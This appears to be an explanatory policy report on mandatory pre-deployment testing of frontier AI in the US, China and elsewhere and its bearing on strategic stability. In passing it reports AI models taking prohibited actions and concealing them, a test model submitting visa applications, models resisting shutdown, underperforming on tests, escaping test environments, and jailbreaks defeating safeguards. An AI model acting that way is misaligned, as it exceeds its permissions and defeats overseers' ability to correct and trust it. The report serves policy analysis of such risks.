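# Mandatory pre-deployment testing of frontier AI and its strategic effects

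## What is pre-deployment testing, and what is strategic stability?

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of an AI model before its developer releases it. It concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Developers have tested their own models for years, and government institutes in Britain and the United States now also test some of them. Legislators in several countries want to make testing mandatory.

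Their reasons are mostly domestic. They worry about models that help people attack computer networks or make biological weapons, and about models that escape their operators' control. But firms in the United States and China build most of the leading models, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the British House of Commons. A rule that delays one country's models, or reveals what they can do, therefore affects the other country. Strategic stability, a term from Cold War nuclear strategy, is the condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for advantage. Whether mandatory testing helps or harms strategic stability is an open question.

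### From training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic trained in late 2025 and early 2026, passed through most of the stages at which a law could intervene. During training, Anthropic saved "snapshots" of the model and tested several of them. It also kept a version with no safeguards. According to Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer publishes its test results, early signs of unusual ability led the company to introduce a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before staff could use it widely. Anthropic feared that the model might damage the company's own systems. The model passed the review, and internal deployment (a developer's use of a model for its own work) began on 24 February 2026.

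Anthropic wrote in a separate risk report that staff then used the model heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks that it carried out largely on its own. The 24-hour review had not caught everything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points to an admission in Anthropic's documents that the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. Long runs across networked systems were hard to reproduce in a short test.

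Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested the model for cyberattack skills, loss of control, manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the cyber tests, it could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, meaning flaws unknown to a program's maker, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because of these results, Anthropic released it only to a small group of partners to use for defence. By June that group had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

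Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that Anthropic put a successor, Claude Fable 5, on general sale on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company also released the same underlying model that day as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards and only to trusted partners.

A law could make testing a condition for continuing training, using a model widely inside the company, giving the first outside customers access, or releasing it generally. It could also require testing before a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall them afterwards. The Commons committee treats internal deployment and irreversible release as control points separate from ordinary release.

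It matters whether testing is required before internal use or only before general release. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally fifteen weeks before the public launch of Fable 5, and a requirement that applied only at general release would have left it free to use the earlier model throughout that time. If a country's lead in AI comes partly from using AI to do AI research, the lead grows during those weeks. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was not yet speeding up research dramatically (its threshold was two years of progress compressed into one), but it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

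### Kinds of test, degrees of obligation

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when testers try hard to draw out its abilities, which is called elicitation. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens appears to know little about them, so Anthropic used a version without safeguards in its assessment of catastrophic risks. Behaviour evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The 24-hour review was a behaviour evaluation. Anthropic's wider testing found rare cases in which its models took actions they knew were prohibited, and even rarer cases in which they seemed to hide having done so. Safeguard evaluations measure whether the protections around a model hold. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that screen for requests about chemical and biological weapons, and pays outsiders who find ways past them.

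Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying capabilities, but a safeguard test would give different results for each. A foreign government has reason to care mainly about the results of capability tests, because safeguards restrict ordinary customers and a developer can lift them for users it chooses.

"Mandatory testing" can also refer to several different obligations, though at the weakest end testing is voluntary. Britain's AI Security Institute examines models before and after release in voluntary collaboration with their developers, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In August 2026, the White House settled on a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The Commons committee complains that such arrangements guarantee neither access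 to a model before release nor any action when the government's assessment differs from the company's.

A duty to test means the developer cannot skip the evaluation, though it may not specify who does the testing or what happens after a bad result. A duty to report requires developers to disclose safety plans, results or accidents, and can exist without a legal requirement to test. California's SB 53, a transparency law that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examined a year after its passage, mainly imposes a duty to report. A power to block lets an authority hold a model back or withdraw it.

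A legislature can enact any of these without the others. An authority that could block a release but had no right to test the model would have to rely on the developer's word. If it could test but not block, it could learn that a model was dangerous and be unable to stop its release. The power to block probably matters most to a rival state, because it is the only one of the four that can stop a release against the developer's wishes.

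### Strategic stability

The word "stability" came into nuclear strategy from elementary physics, as the economist Thomas Schelling recalled in the foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). An equilibrium is stable if it recovers after being disturbed. The nuclear balance of the 1950s looked unstable because of the position of the American bombers. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the research institute RAND, calculated that 120 Soviet bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47s that the United States planned to move to overseas bases in a crisis. In 1953 the United States had almost ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, but its planners still feared losing most of their striking force on the ground. Wohlstetter called the balance "precarious" in his RAND paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror*.

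Schelling argued that when both sides are in this position, each has a reason to attack simply because the other might, even if neither wants a war. Each must worry, he wrote, about an enemy "striking us to keep us from striking him to keep him from striking us". *Strategy and Arms Control*, which Schelling published with the political scientist Morton Halperin in 1961, opens with this problem. It says the worst feature of the new weapons was the advantage they might give to whoever started a war.

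The remedy was forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, and it worked best if both sides had them. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, told senators he was pleased that the Soviets were protecting their missiles. When some of them asked why he did not prefer an enemy he could disarm, he answered that the Soviets would not consider attacking unless they believed they were vulnerable to attack.

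Writers since then have separated two parts of the idea. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) defines crisis stability as neither side having much incentive to strike first when tension is high, and arms-race stability as neither having much incentive to build up its weapons. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) regards them as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears a first strike can fire within minutes, put its forces on alert within hours, move weapons within months or build new ones over years. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan the summer before. Acton thinks this partly explains Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba, a slow response that then led to crisis instability.

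Crisis stability and arms-race stability are still worth separating, because a single measure can strengthen one and weaken the other. For example, publishing how strong a model is might help in a crisis by calming a rival that had feared something worse, but it might also persuade the rival to spend more on catching up.

Strategic stability has never had a settled meaning. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on a use of the term in 1990. Acton found that much of the Chinese literature doubted whether it applied between unequal powers such as China and the United States. Other critics object that wars have political causes and that the arrangement of weapons is seldom decisive. Acton accepts that wars have political causes, but replies that when relations have already broken down, for whatever reason, it is better if nobody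 feels pressed to shoot first.

Applying the idea to AI is an analogy, and it is inexact in one important way. Schelling's theory is about pre-emption, an attack by a state that believes its enemy is about to strike. With AI, people mostly fear preventive attacks, including sabotage, meant to stop a rival from gaining an advantage later. American officials of the 1950s knew the difference. They wrote pre-emption into their war plans, while the government's main strategy paper of 1950 called preventive war "generally unacceptable to Americans".

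### Why a rival's lead is alarming

Some of the fear is military. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects the main scenarios, in which AI can locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or makes a missile defence nearly perfect. Either would strip a nuclear state of its power to retaliate, which would recreate the bomber problem. The other source of fear is that AI progress may compound. If AI systems speed up the research that produces the next systems, a lead of a few months might widen instead of closing, and the state that is behind may decide it has to act soon or not at all.

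The political scientist James Fearon argues against these military scenarios in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. His reasons are that a defender can use decoys, move launchers at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks, while the attacker can never rehearse the strike under real conditions. This seems a strong argument about what AI could do, but, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection, leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A leader who believes a rival is close to a disarming strike could attack even if no such strike is possible.

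This is why uncertainty about a lead can matter as much as the lead itself. Satellites can count missile silos, but outsiders can hardly see progress in AI, which sits in datasets, private code and rented computing power. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking), when governments must guess at each other's progress. A state that overrates its rival may race or act aggressively, and one that underrates its rival may enter a confrontation it expects to win. Americans made the first mistake in the 1950s, when they feared that the Soviet Union led in bombers and missiles, though it turned out not to.

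Kreps relies on reasoning and history and does not measure how governments respond to AI. Testing is relevant because she lists published evaluations among the signals that could reduce the guesswork.

### How testing might bear on stability

Arms control is military cooperation between potential enemies to avoid a war neither wants, to reduce the costs and risks of competing, and to limit the violence if war comes. This is Schelling and Halperin's definition, which Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) calls the most widely used. It does not require a treaty. Michael Krepon stresses in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) that Schelling and Halperin also counted unilateral steps and tacit restraint, so a testing law that one country passes alone could in principle qualify.

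Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, think it is especially hard for AI because civilian and military systems are often identical in function. Inspectors would therefore have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets.

Confidence-building measures are usually voluntary steps that reduce uncertainty between states, such as crisis hotlines or invitations to watch military exercises. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists system cards and the sharing of evaluations among such measures for AI. President Eisenhower made an early proposal of this kind in 1955. Under his "Open Skies" plan, each superpower would give the other a blueprint of its military establishments and let the other photograph them from the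 air. The Soviet Union refused, arguing in part that the information would help an enemy plan a surprise attack.

Testing could affect stability in three ways. It can change the model or its release date. For example, the cyber results for Mythos Preview kept that model from the public, and a foreign government might have found this reassuring or might have seen a chance to catch up. Testing also produces information, which could correct a rival's exaggerated fears or confirm accurate ones. Finally, it may signal intent. Schelling thought a country should want its enemy to see "through his own eyes" that no attack was coming, and a government that gives something up by holding back its own companies' models might hope to convey something similar. It is less clear that a rival would read it that way, because testing a hacking tool can show caution but also reveals that the tool exists.

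## What must American developers do before releasing a frontier model?

As of early December 2026, no American statute requires developers to submit frontier models for testing before release. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The federal government relies on voluntary agreements, an executive order that creates no licensing power, and pledges with dates attached. But in June 2026 federal officials changed the terms on which Anthropic and OpenAI offered their strongest models, and several observers now call the American system de facto licensing.

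### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the Commerce Department. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which mostly sets measurement standards, and was originally called the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, NIST announced the institute's first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release. Testing continued after the Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025.

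One of the first tests, in autumn 2024, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before its release, the American institute and its British counterpart examined the model's skill in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards. Publicly available jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat safeguards) worked in most cases. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their findings in November. The release did not depend on those findings.

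Developers also hand over versions of their models that customers never see. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it had let both institutes work with versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. Some tests also require classified information. A company cannot judge alone whether its model reveals how to design a nuclear weapon, because its staff are not legally allowed to hold the information needed to check. Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for American warheads.

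CAISI cannot force a developer to sign an agreement, and it has no authority of its own to delay a model's release if it finds the test results alarming.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump changed direction on AI when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the White House had spent months dismissing national security worries about AI and trying to override state safety laws. Its tone shifted after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

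The order sets up a staged procedure, which Reddy describes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. National security agencies build a classified benchmark that measures a model's cyber capabilities. A developer may then ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft allowed 90 days. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the cut because 90 days is longer than a product cycle. The order also expressly states that it creates no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting, according to *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer.

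The 30-day review period comes before the first outside partners receive a model, so a review would take place earlier than under a rule tied to general release, but it would not delay internal deployment. For Mythos Preview, a 30-day review could have fitted between the first internal use in February and the announcement in April without any delay.

The benchmark is also narrow. HSF Kramer describes the review as covering advanced cyber capabilities and other national security concerns, but a cyber test determines which models are reviewed. A model with modest hacking ability but unusual ability in biology or AI research might never qualify.

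Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and declined to make it public, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The question about sharing matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also examines American models before release. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that the hacking tests should stay secret, but recommends a public threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether they are under review.

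The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out that this excludes the most advanced Chinese systems, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, and that a voluntary scheme could hardly have reached labs in a rival country anyway. Any delay therefore falls on American companies.

### Does a release need the administration's approval?

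In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that a bill requiring federal approval for every advanced model would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only". ARI (2026), an advocacy group with its own plan for federal legislation, makes the stronger claim that the administration is "regularly preventing" releases based on unspecified criteria. Two cases from June 2026 support these claims, and officials used different methods in each.

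The first concerned Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Within days the government used export controls to bar foreigners from using Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) calls "chaotic". In *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, Mills (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. Such a letter requires a single company to get a licence to export a particular item, even if the general rules do not. Mills calls this the first direct use of American export controls on model weights.

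Export law does not formally forbid a company from selling to Americans at home, but it can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Online services seldom know their customers' nationality, so a company offering controlled technology online must check every user, close the service or obtain a licence, and the penalties for breaking export law include prison. The same rule could in principle apply to a developer's own foreign staff, which would slow internal work too.

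OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came next. According to RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026), the company confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer the new models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI objected to making such vetting permanent, but considered it the best route to wider access for the time being. HSF Kramer describes the government's part as a request, and no published order compelled OpenAI to agree. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department restrict a competitor's product, which probably made the request harder to refuse.

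These cases support a narrower claim than the one Hashim and colleagues make. They show that the administration can restrict a frontier model when it wants to, and that a company that depends on foreign customers can hardly resist, but they don't show that every model needs permission. Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the order, and the government intervened only after the launch. Later practice under the August framework may be closer to routine approval, as ARI's word "regularly" implies, but the framework's secrecy prevents outsiders from counting how many models officials have held back or cleared.

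An ordinary licensing system also gives the applicant published criteria, a decision and usually a right of appeal. American developers learn what officials object to only when the objection is made. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, indirectly confirms that the existing powers are real. He criticises a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, and that *Politico* published in October, because the bill would arguably make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today.

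### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026 the heads of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with Trump on "super intelligence", a loose term for AI well beyond human ability. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

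The following month Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to decide what the federal government should do about the technology. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. Its members also include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The group held its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day work period ending in mid-February 2027. It commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and did not discuss new laws or rules.

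The group's early work has mostly concerned accidents. One of its first cases was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the group's vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Officials would learn from such a system what had gone wrong with a model, often after its developer had begun using it.

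The accord contained four commitments but set no deadlines. The companies and the task force agreed on some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

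All of this concerns how a company organises itself, and none of the dated commitments requires a developer to hold back a particular model until it has been tested. A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, since nothing fixes when the auditor must finish. The pledges are voluntary, but they may still have some legal effect. A company that publicly promised an audit and quietly dropped it would risk action by the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is another vice chair of the task force.

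### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a company's written account of how it will assess and control severe risks.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must send state officials further summaries about risks from internal use. The law indirectly requires testing, because a developer must carry out any evaluations it has promised in its framework. But the developer chooses the tests and decides what results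 are acceptable, and it can change the framework if it explains why. The state cannot block a model's release based on the findings.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

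Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. They examine the developer rather than testing each model before deployment, so a company could release several models between audits without the law delaying any of the releases.

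All three laws require disclosure, and the Illinois law adds an audit. No state requires an outside test before release. This may change, but policy so far is moving towards copying this approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks, and Ziosi and her co-authors expect how California carries out SB 53 to matter well beyond the state.

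### The bills in Congress

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress that did not become law, would have set up a secure federal programme of mandatory testing so that lawmakers could base regulation on measured results. In June 2026 a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed independent audits and transparency duties but only a voluntary federal testing programme. It also included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because it would override so much state law.

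By December the main proposals had become much stricter, and none would override stronger state laws. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft on 2 December (the date Targeted News Service gives). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, whose first version appeared in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte as co-leader. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

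The table relies mainly on Hashim and colleagues' comparison, with details from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which describes the July version of FRONTIER. A dash means these sources give no detail on that point.

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
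|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models | Advanced AI models | Frontier models; the July version covered those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who tests | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Does internal deployment count? | Yes, testing comes before internal use as well as release | The approval requirement attaches to release | – |
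| Standard | Safety standards set by the government | Government approval | No binding federal safety standards |
| Who can block | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by refusing approval | The government |
| What developers disclose | Safety frameworks, incident reports and other information | – | The July version's full title promises "national transparency" and "reporting" |
| When duties begin | Emergency power to halt models almost at once; most other duties after 18 months | – | – |

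Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act clearly requires testing before internal deployment. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capability, or limit the inputs to their development, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These provisions could affect a country's lead more directly than any check made when a model goes on sale.

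The 18-month delay weakens the bill considerably. If Congress had passed it on the day the draft appeared, most of its duties would have begun in June 2028. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model in an emergency but would lack the new testing system meant to identify such emergencies. The Secretary would have to rely on voluntary tests, intelligence or the developer's own account.

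MONITOR would bar a developer from releasing an advanced model until it had approval, whereas the SAFE AI Act lets the Secretary step in to stop a release. FRONTIER lets the government block a release but sets no binding safety standard for doing so, so the decision depends more on the judgment of whoever holds office. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, has proposed a stricter law, the AI Threat Prevention Act.

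Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy, who said companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide use. One Republican sponsor is still far from majority support. In December, Trahan was still talking to Obernolte about the revised FRONTIER Act.

### When the clock runs out

A time limit on evaluation protects developers from waiting indefinitely. But if a developer may release its model once the period ends, a slow evaluation has the same effect as a favourable result. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about a blueprint for federal legislation, writing that the blueprint's gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". For the requirement to be effective, CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

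An example with invented numbers shows how much capacity that might take. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year, a full assessment takes one team 25 days, and the law allows 30 days. The 30 models need 750 team-days a year. Three teams can supply 1,095, which appears to be enough.

Suppose four developers submit models on the same day, as competitors well might. Three teams test the first three models and finish on day 25. One team then starts on the fourth, but its developer may release it five days later, when only a fifth of the assessment is done. To guarantee every model a full test even if all five developers submit together, the evaluator needs five teams, which on average would be idle more than half the time. Legislators rarely like paying for idle staff, but without the spare capacity, developers could release models that haven't been fully tested in the busiest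 weeks.

Extending the duty to internal deployment would increase the number of assessments. If each developer also used three intermediate versions internally for every model it released, and the law covered them all, the total would rise from 30 to 120 a year. That would require nine teams even if the assessments were evenly spaced. The SAFE AI Act's approach of placing evaluators inside companies might shorten each assessment, because they could learn a system and prepare their tests during training, but more evaluators would still be needed.

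More staff cannot shorten some tests, such as watching a model work for weeks on a long task. If such a test needs 40 days, a 30-day limit rules it out. But if the limit were raised to 90 days and reviews took that long, a company that replaces its models more often than every 90 days would have the next model ready before the evaluator had cleared the last one.

The United States once regulated medicines with a deadline of this kind. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an agency reviewer, received the application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She repeatedly found the evidence incomplete, and each request for more restarted the 60 days. She still had not cleared the drug in late 1961, when doctors in Germany linked it to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress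 changed the law to require the agency's explicit approval before a new drug could be sold.

The parallel is only partial, because Kelsey could wait for evidence to accumulate in other countries, while waiting on a new AI model would be useful only if someone else were already using it. But her case shows the value of being able to pause a review deadline. The published terms of Executive Order 14409 do not give the government that power. If a 30-day review ended with questions unanswered, officials would have to persuade the developer to wait or use another instrument, such as an export-control letter.

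MONITOR would make approval a condition of release, so a shortage of evaluators would delay companies instead of letting models through untested. This is safer in one sense, but it shifts the pressure onto the evaluator. Officials would be tempted to shorten the tests or approve models on thin evidence because several companies could be waiting and losing money each week. Complaints that the delay was helping China would add to that pressure.

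The choice of evaluator also affects testing capacity. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations, which could grow faster than a government office if developers paid their fees. But an evaluator that depends on those fees has some reason to be lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that the blueprint it examined assumed a private testing industry that did not yet exist. It suggested that government testing might be quicker and more independent, since there were only about five frontier developers.

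Liability can partly make up for a weak testing requirement. The institute argued that developers should be liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, though it thought the blueprint's one-sentence principle needed much more work before a court could apply it. The SAFE AI Act includes a version of this principle, making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Liability would give a company a reason to finish the tests even after its 30 days had expired, at least for harms that a court could trace to the company and that it could afford to pay for.

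## What do China, the European Union and Britain require?

Chinese rules, unlike any American statute, already require a company to clear a government check before it offers a generative AI service to the public. That check is almost entirely about content and barely covers hacking, biological weapons or loss of control. EU law does cover those dangers but leaves most of the testing to developers. Britain has one of the world's most experienced testing bodies, but it has no legal right to see a model.

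### Filing an AI service in China

China introduced some of the first binding national rules on AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). The rules covered recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and video, and generative systems such as ChatGPT. The rules on generative systems, known as the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August 2023.

In *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, Hogue-Spears identifies Article 17 as the provision that matters for release. It applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any public chatbot. Before opening such a service, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the government.

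The company tests the service itself or hires someone to do it. It sends the results, with documents about its training data and safeguards, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. That office reviews the file and passes it to the national administration, which makes the final decision. Officials can also test the service with their own questions. A company that only builds an app on a model already on file has a simpler registration process.

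The procedure can be quick. Baidu released Ernie Bot 16 days after the rules took effect, and by April 2025 companies had filed 346 services.

China's regulator publishes lists of the services it has accepted, with the company's name and the date, and an app must display the filing number of its model. Companies must also tell users about a service's limitations and summarize the models behind it. Only the company and the regulator see the assessment itself, so a foreign government can learn that a Chinese service passed but not how it scored.

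### What the Chinese test measures

The details are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has translated it into English.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, and spreading harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination. Another 12 are commercial wrongs, such as leaking trade secrets, or violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The remaining two are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

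A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it must update every month. At least 50 questions must address each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 20 must address each of the other 14 risks. Passing requires at least 90 percent of the sampled answers to be free of all 31 risks.

Another two sets, each with at least 500 questions, test whether the model refuses only when it should. The model should refuse every question in one set and answer every question in the other, which includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore cannot pass by training its model to avoid all political questions.

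None of the 31 risks is specifically about cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Some are broad enough to cover dangerous requests. For example, a company could include a question about nerve agents under "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". But the question would show only whether the model answers. A model with strong hacking skills that refuses to use them would pass, because nobody has to remove its safeguards and test what it can do.

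The 90 percent threshold is also too lenient for these dangers. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. A regulator might tolerate that failure rate for offensive remarks, but hardly for working instructions for a weapon.

The standard's security rules require companies to inspect models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), audit the software they use and keep training systems separate from those serving customers. These rules protect the service from attackers but do not measure what the service could do to other networks.

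It is also unclear how strictly officials apply the standard. The translation's editors doubt that the more demanding parts are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

### Models outside the Chinese rules

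Hogue-Spears points out that the Interim Measures regulate services rather than models and don't cover research or internal tools. A Chinese developer can therefore use a new model for its own AI research indefinitely without filing anything. A service offered only to customers abroad also seems to fall outside the rules, since they apply to services for the public in mainland China.

It is less clear whether a developer has to file if it releases only a model's weights. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface, and a downloadable file is neither. The most likely reading is that publishing weights alone does not require a filing, but using them to run a public service in China does. Most leading Chinese developers run a chatbot on the same model, so they have to file anyway, but the content test does not limit what people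 abroad do with the weights.

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 discussion among the newsletter's analysts, supports this reading. One analyst says the government "does not seem to monitor model releases for cyber or bio capabilities" and that the open-weight Kimi K3 came out without visible scrutiny. The same analyst notes that developers talk to regulators regularly and would probably seek informal approval before releasing anything alarming. Outsiders like this analyst would be unlikely to see those conversations.

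### What changed in China in 2026

Official guidance now describes the dangers that the filing test omits. In September TC260, the committee responsible for cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework warns of agents that launch cyberattacks on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task. It also describes models that resisted shutdown, performed worse on purpose when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. The preface raises the possibility that AI will improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. Earlier editions already listed the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk.

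The framework is good evidence that Chinese officials worry about much the same risks as Western officials, but it is not binding and does not oblige any developer to test for them before release. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), calls it a yardstick that regulators can use when supervising companies.

Binding rules may follow. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had begun to build a safety benchmark, although the concerns mentioned were data leaks and hallucinations. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which summarises reports by Bloomberg and others, describes planned standards that would apply from the development stage, with no timetable. Enforcement in 2026 has focused on labelling AI-generated content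 and on rules for particular industries, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).

Hogue-Spears expects Beijing to keep the filing system and add disclosure of cyber and autonomous capabilities and stricter checks after retraining. This seems plausible, since the procedure already exists and would need only a new standard. But running a question bank is much easier than finding out whether a model can break into a company's network, and the regulator would need people who can test for that.

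Separately, Hogue-Spears reports that China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer of 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

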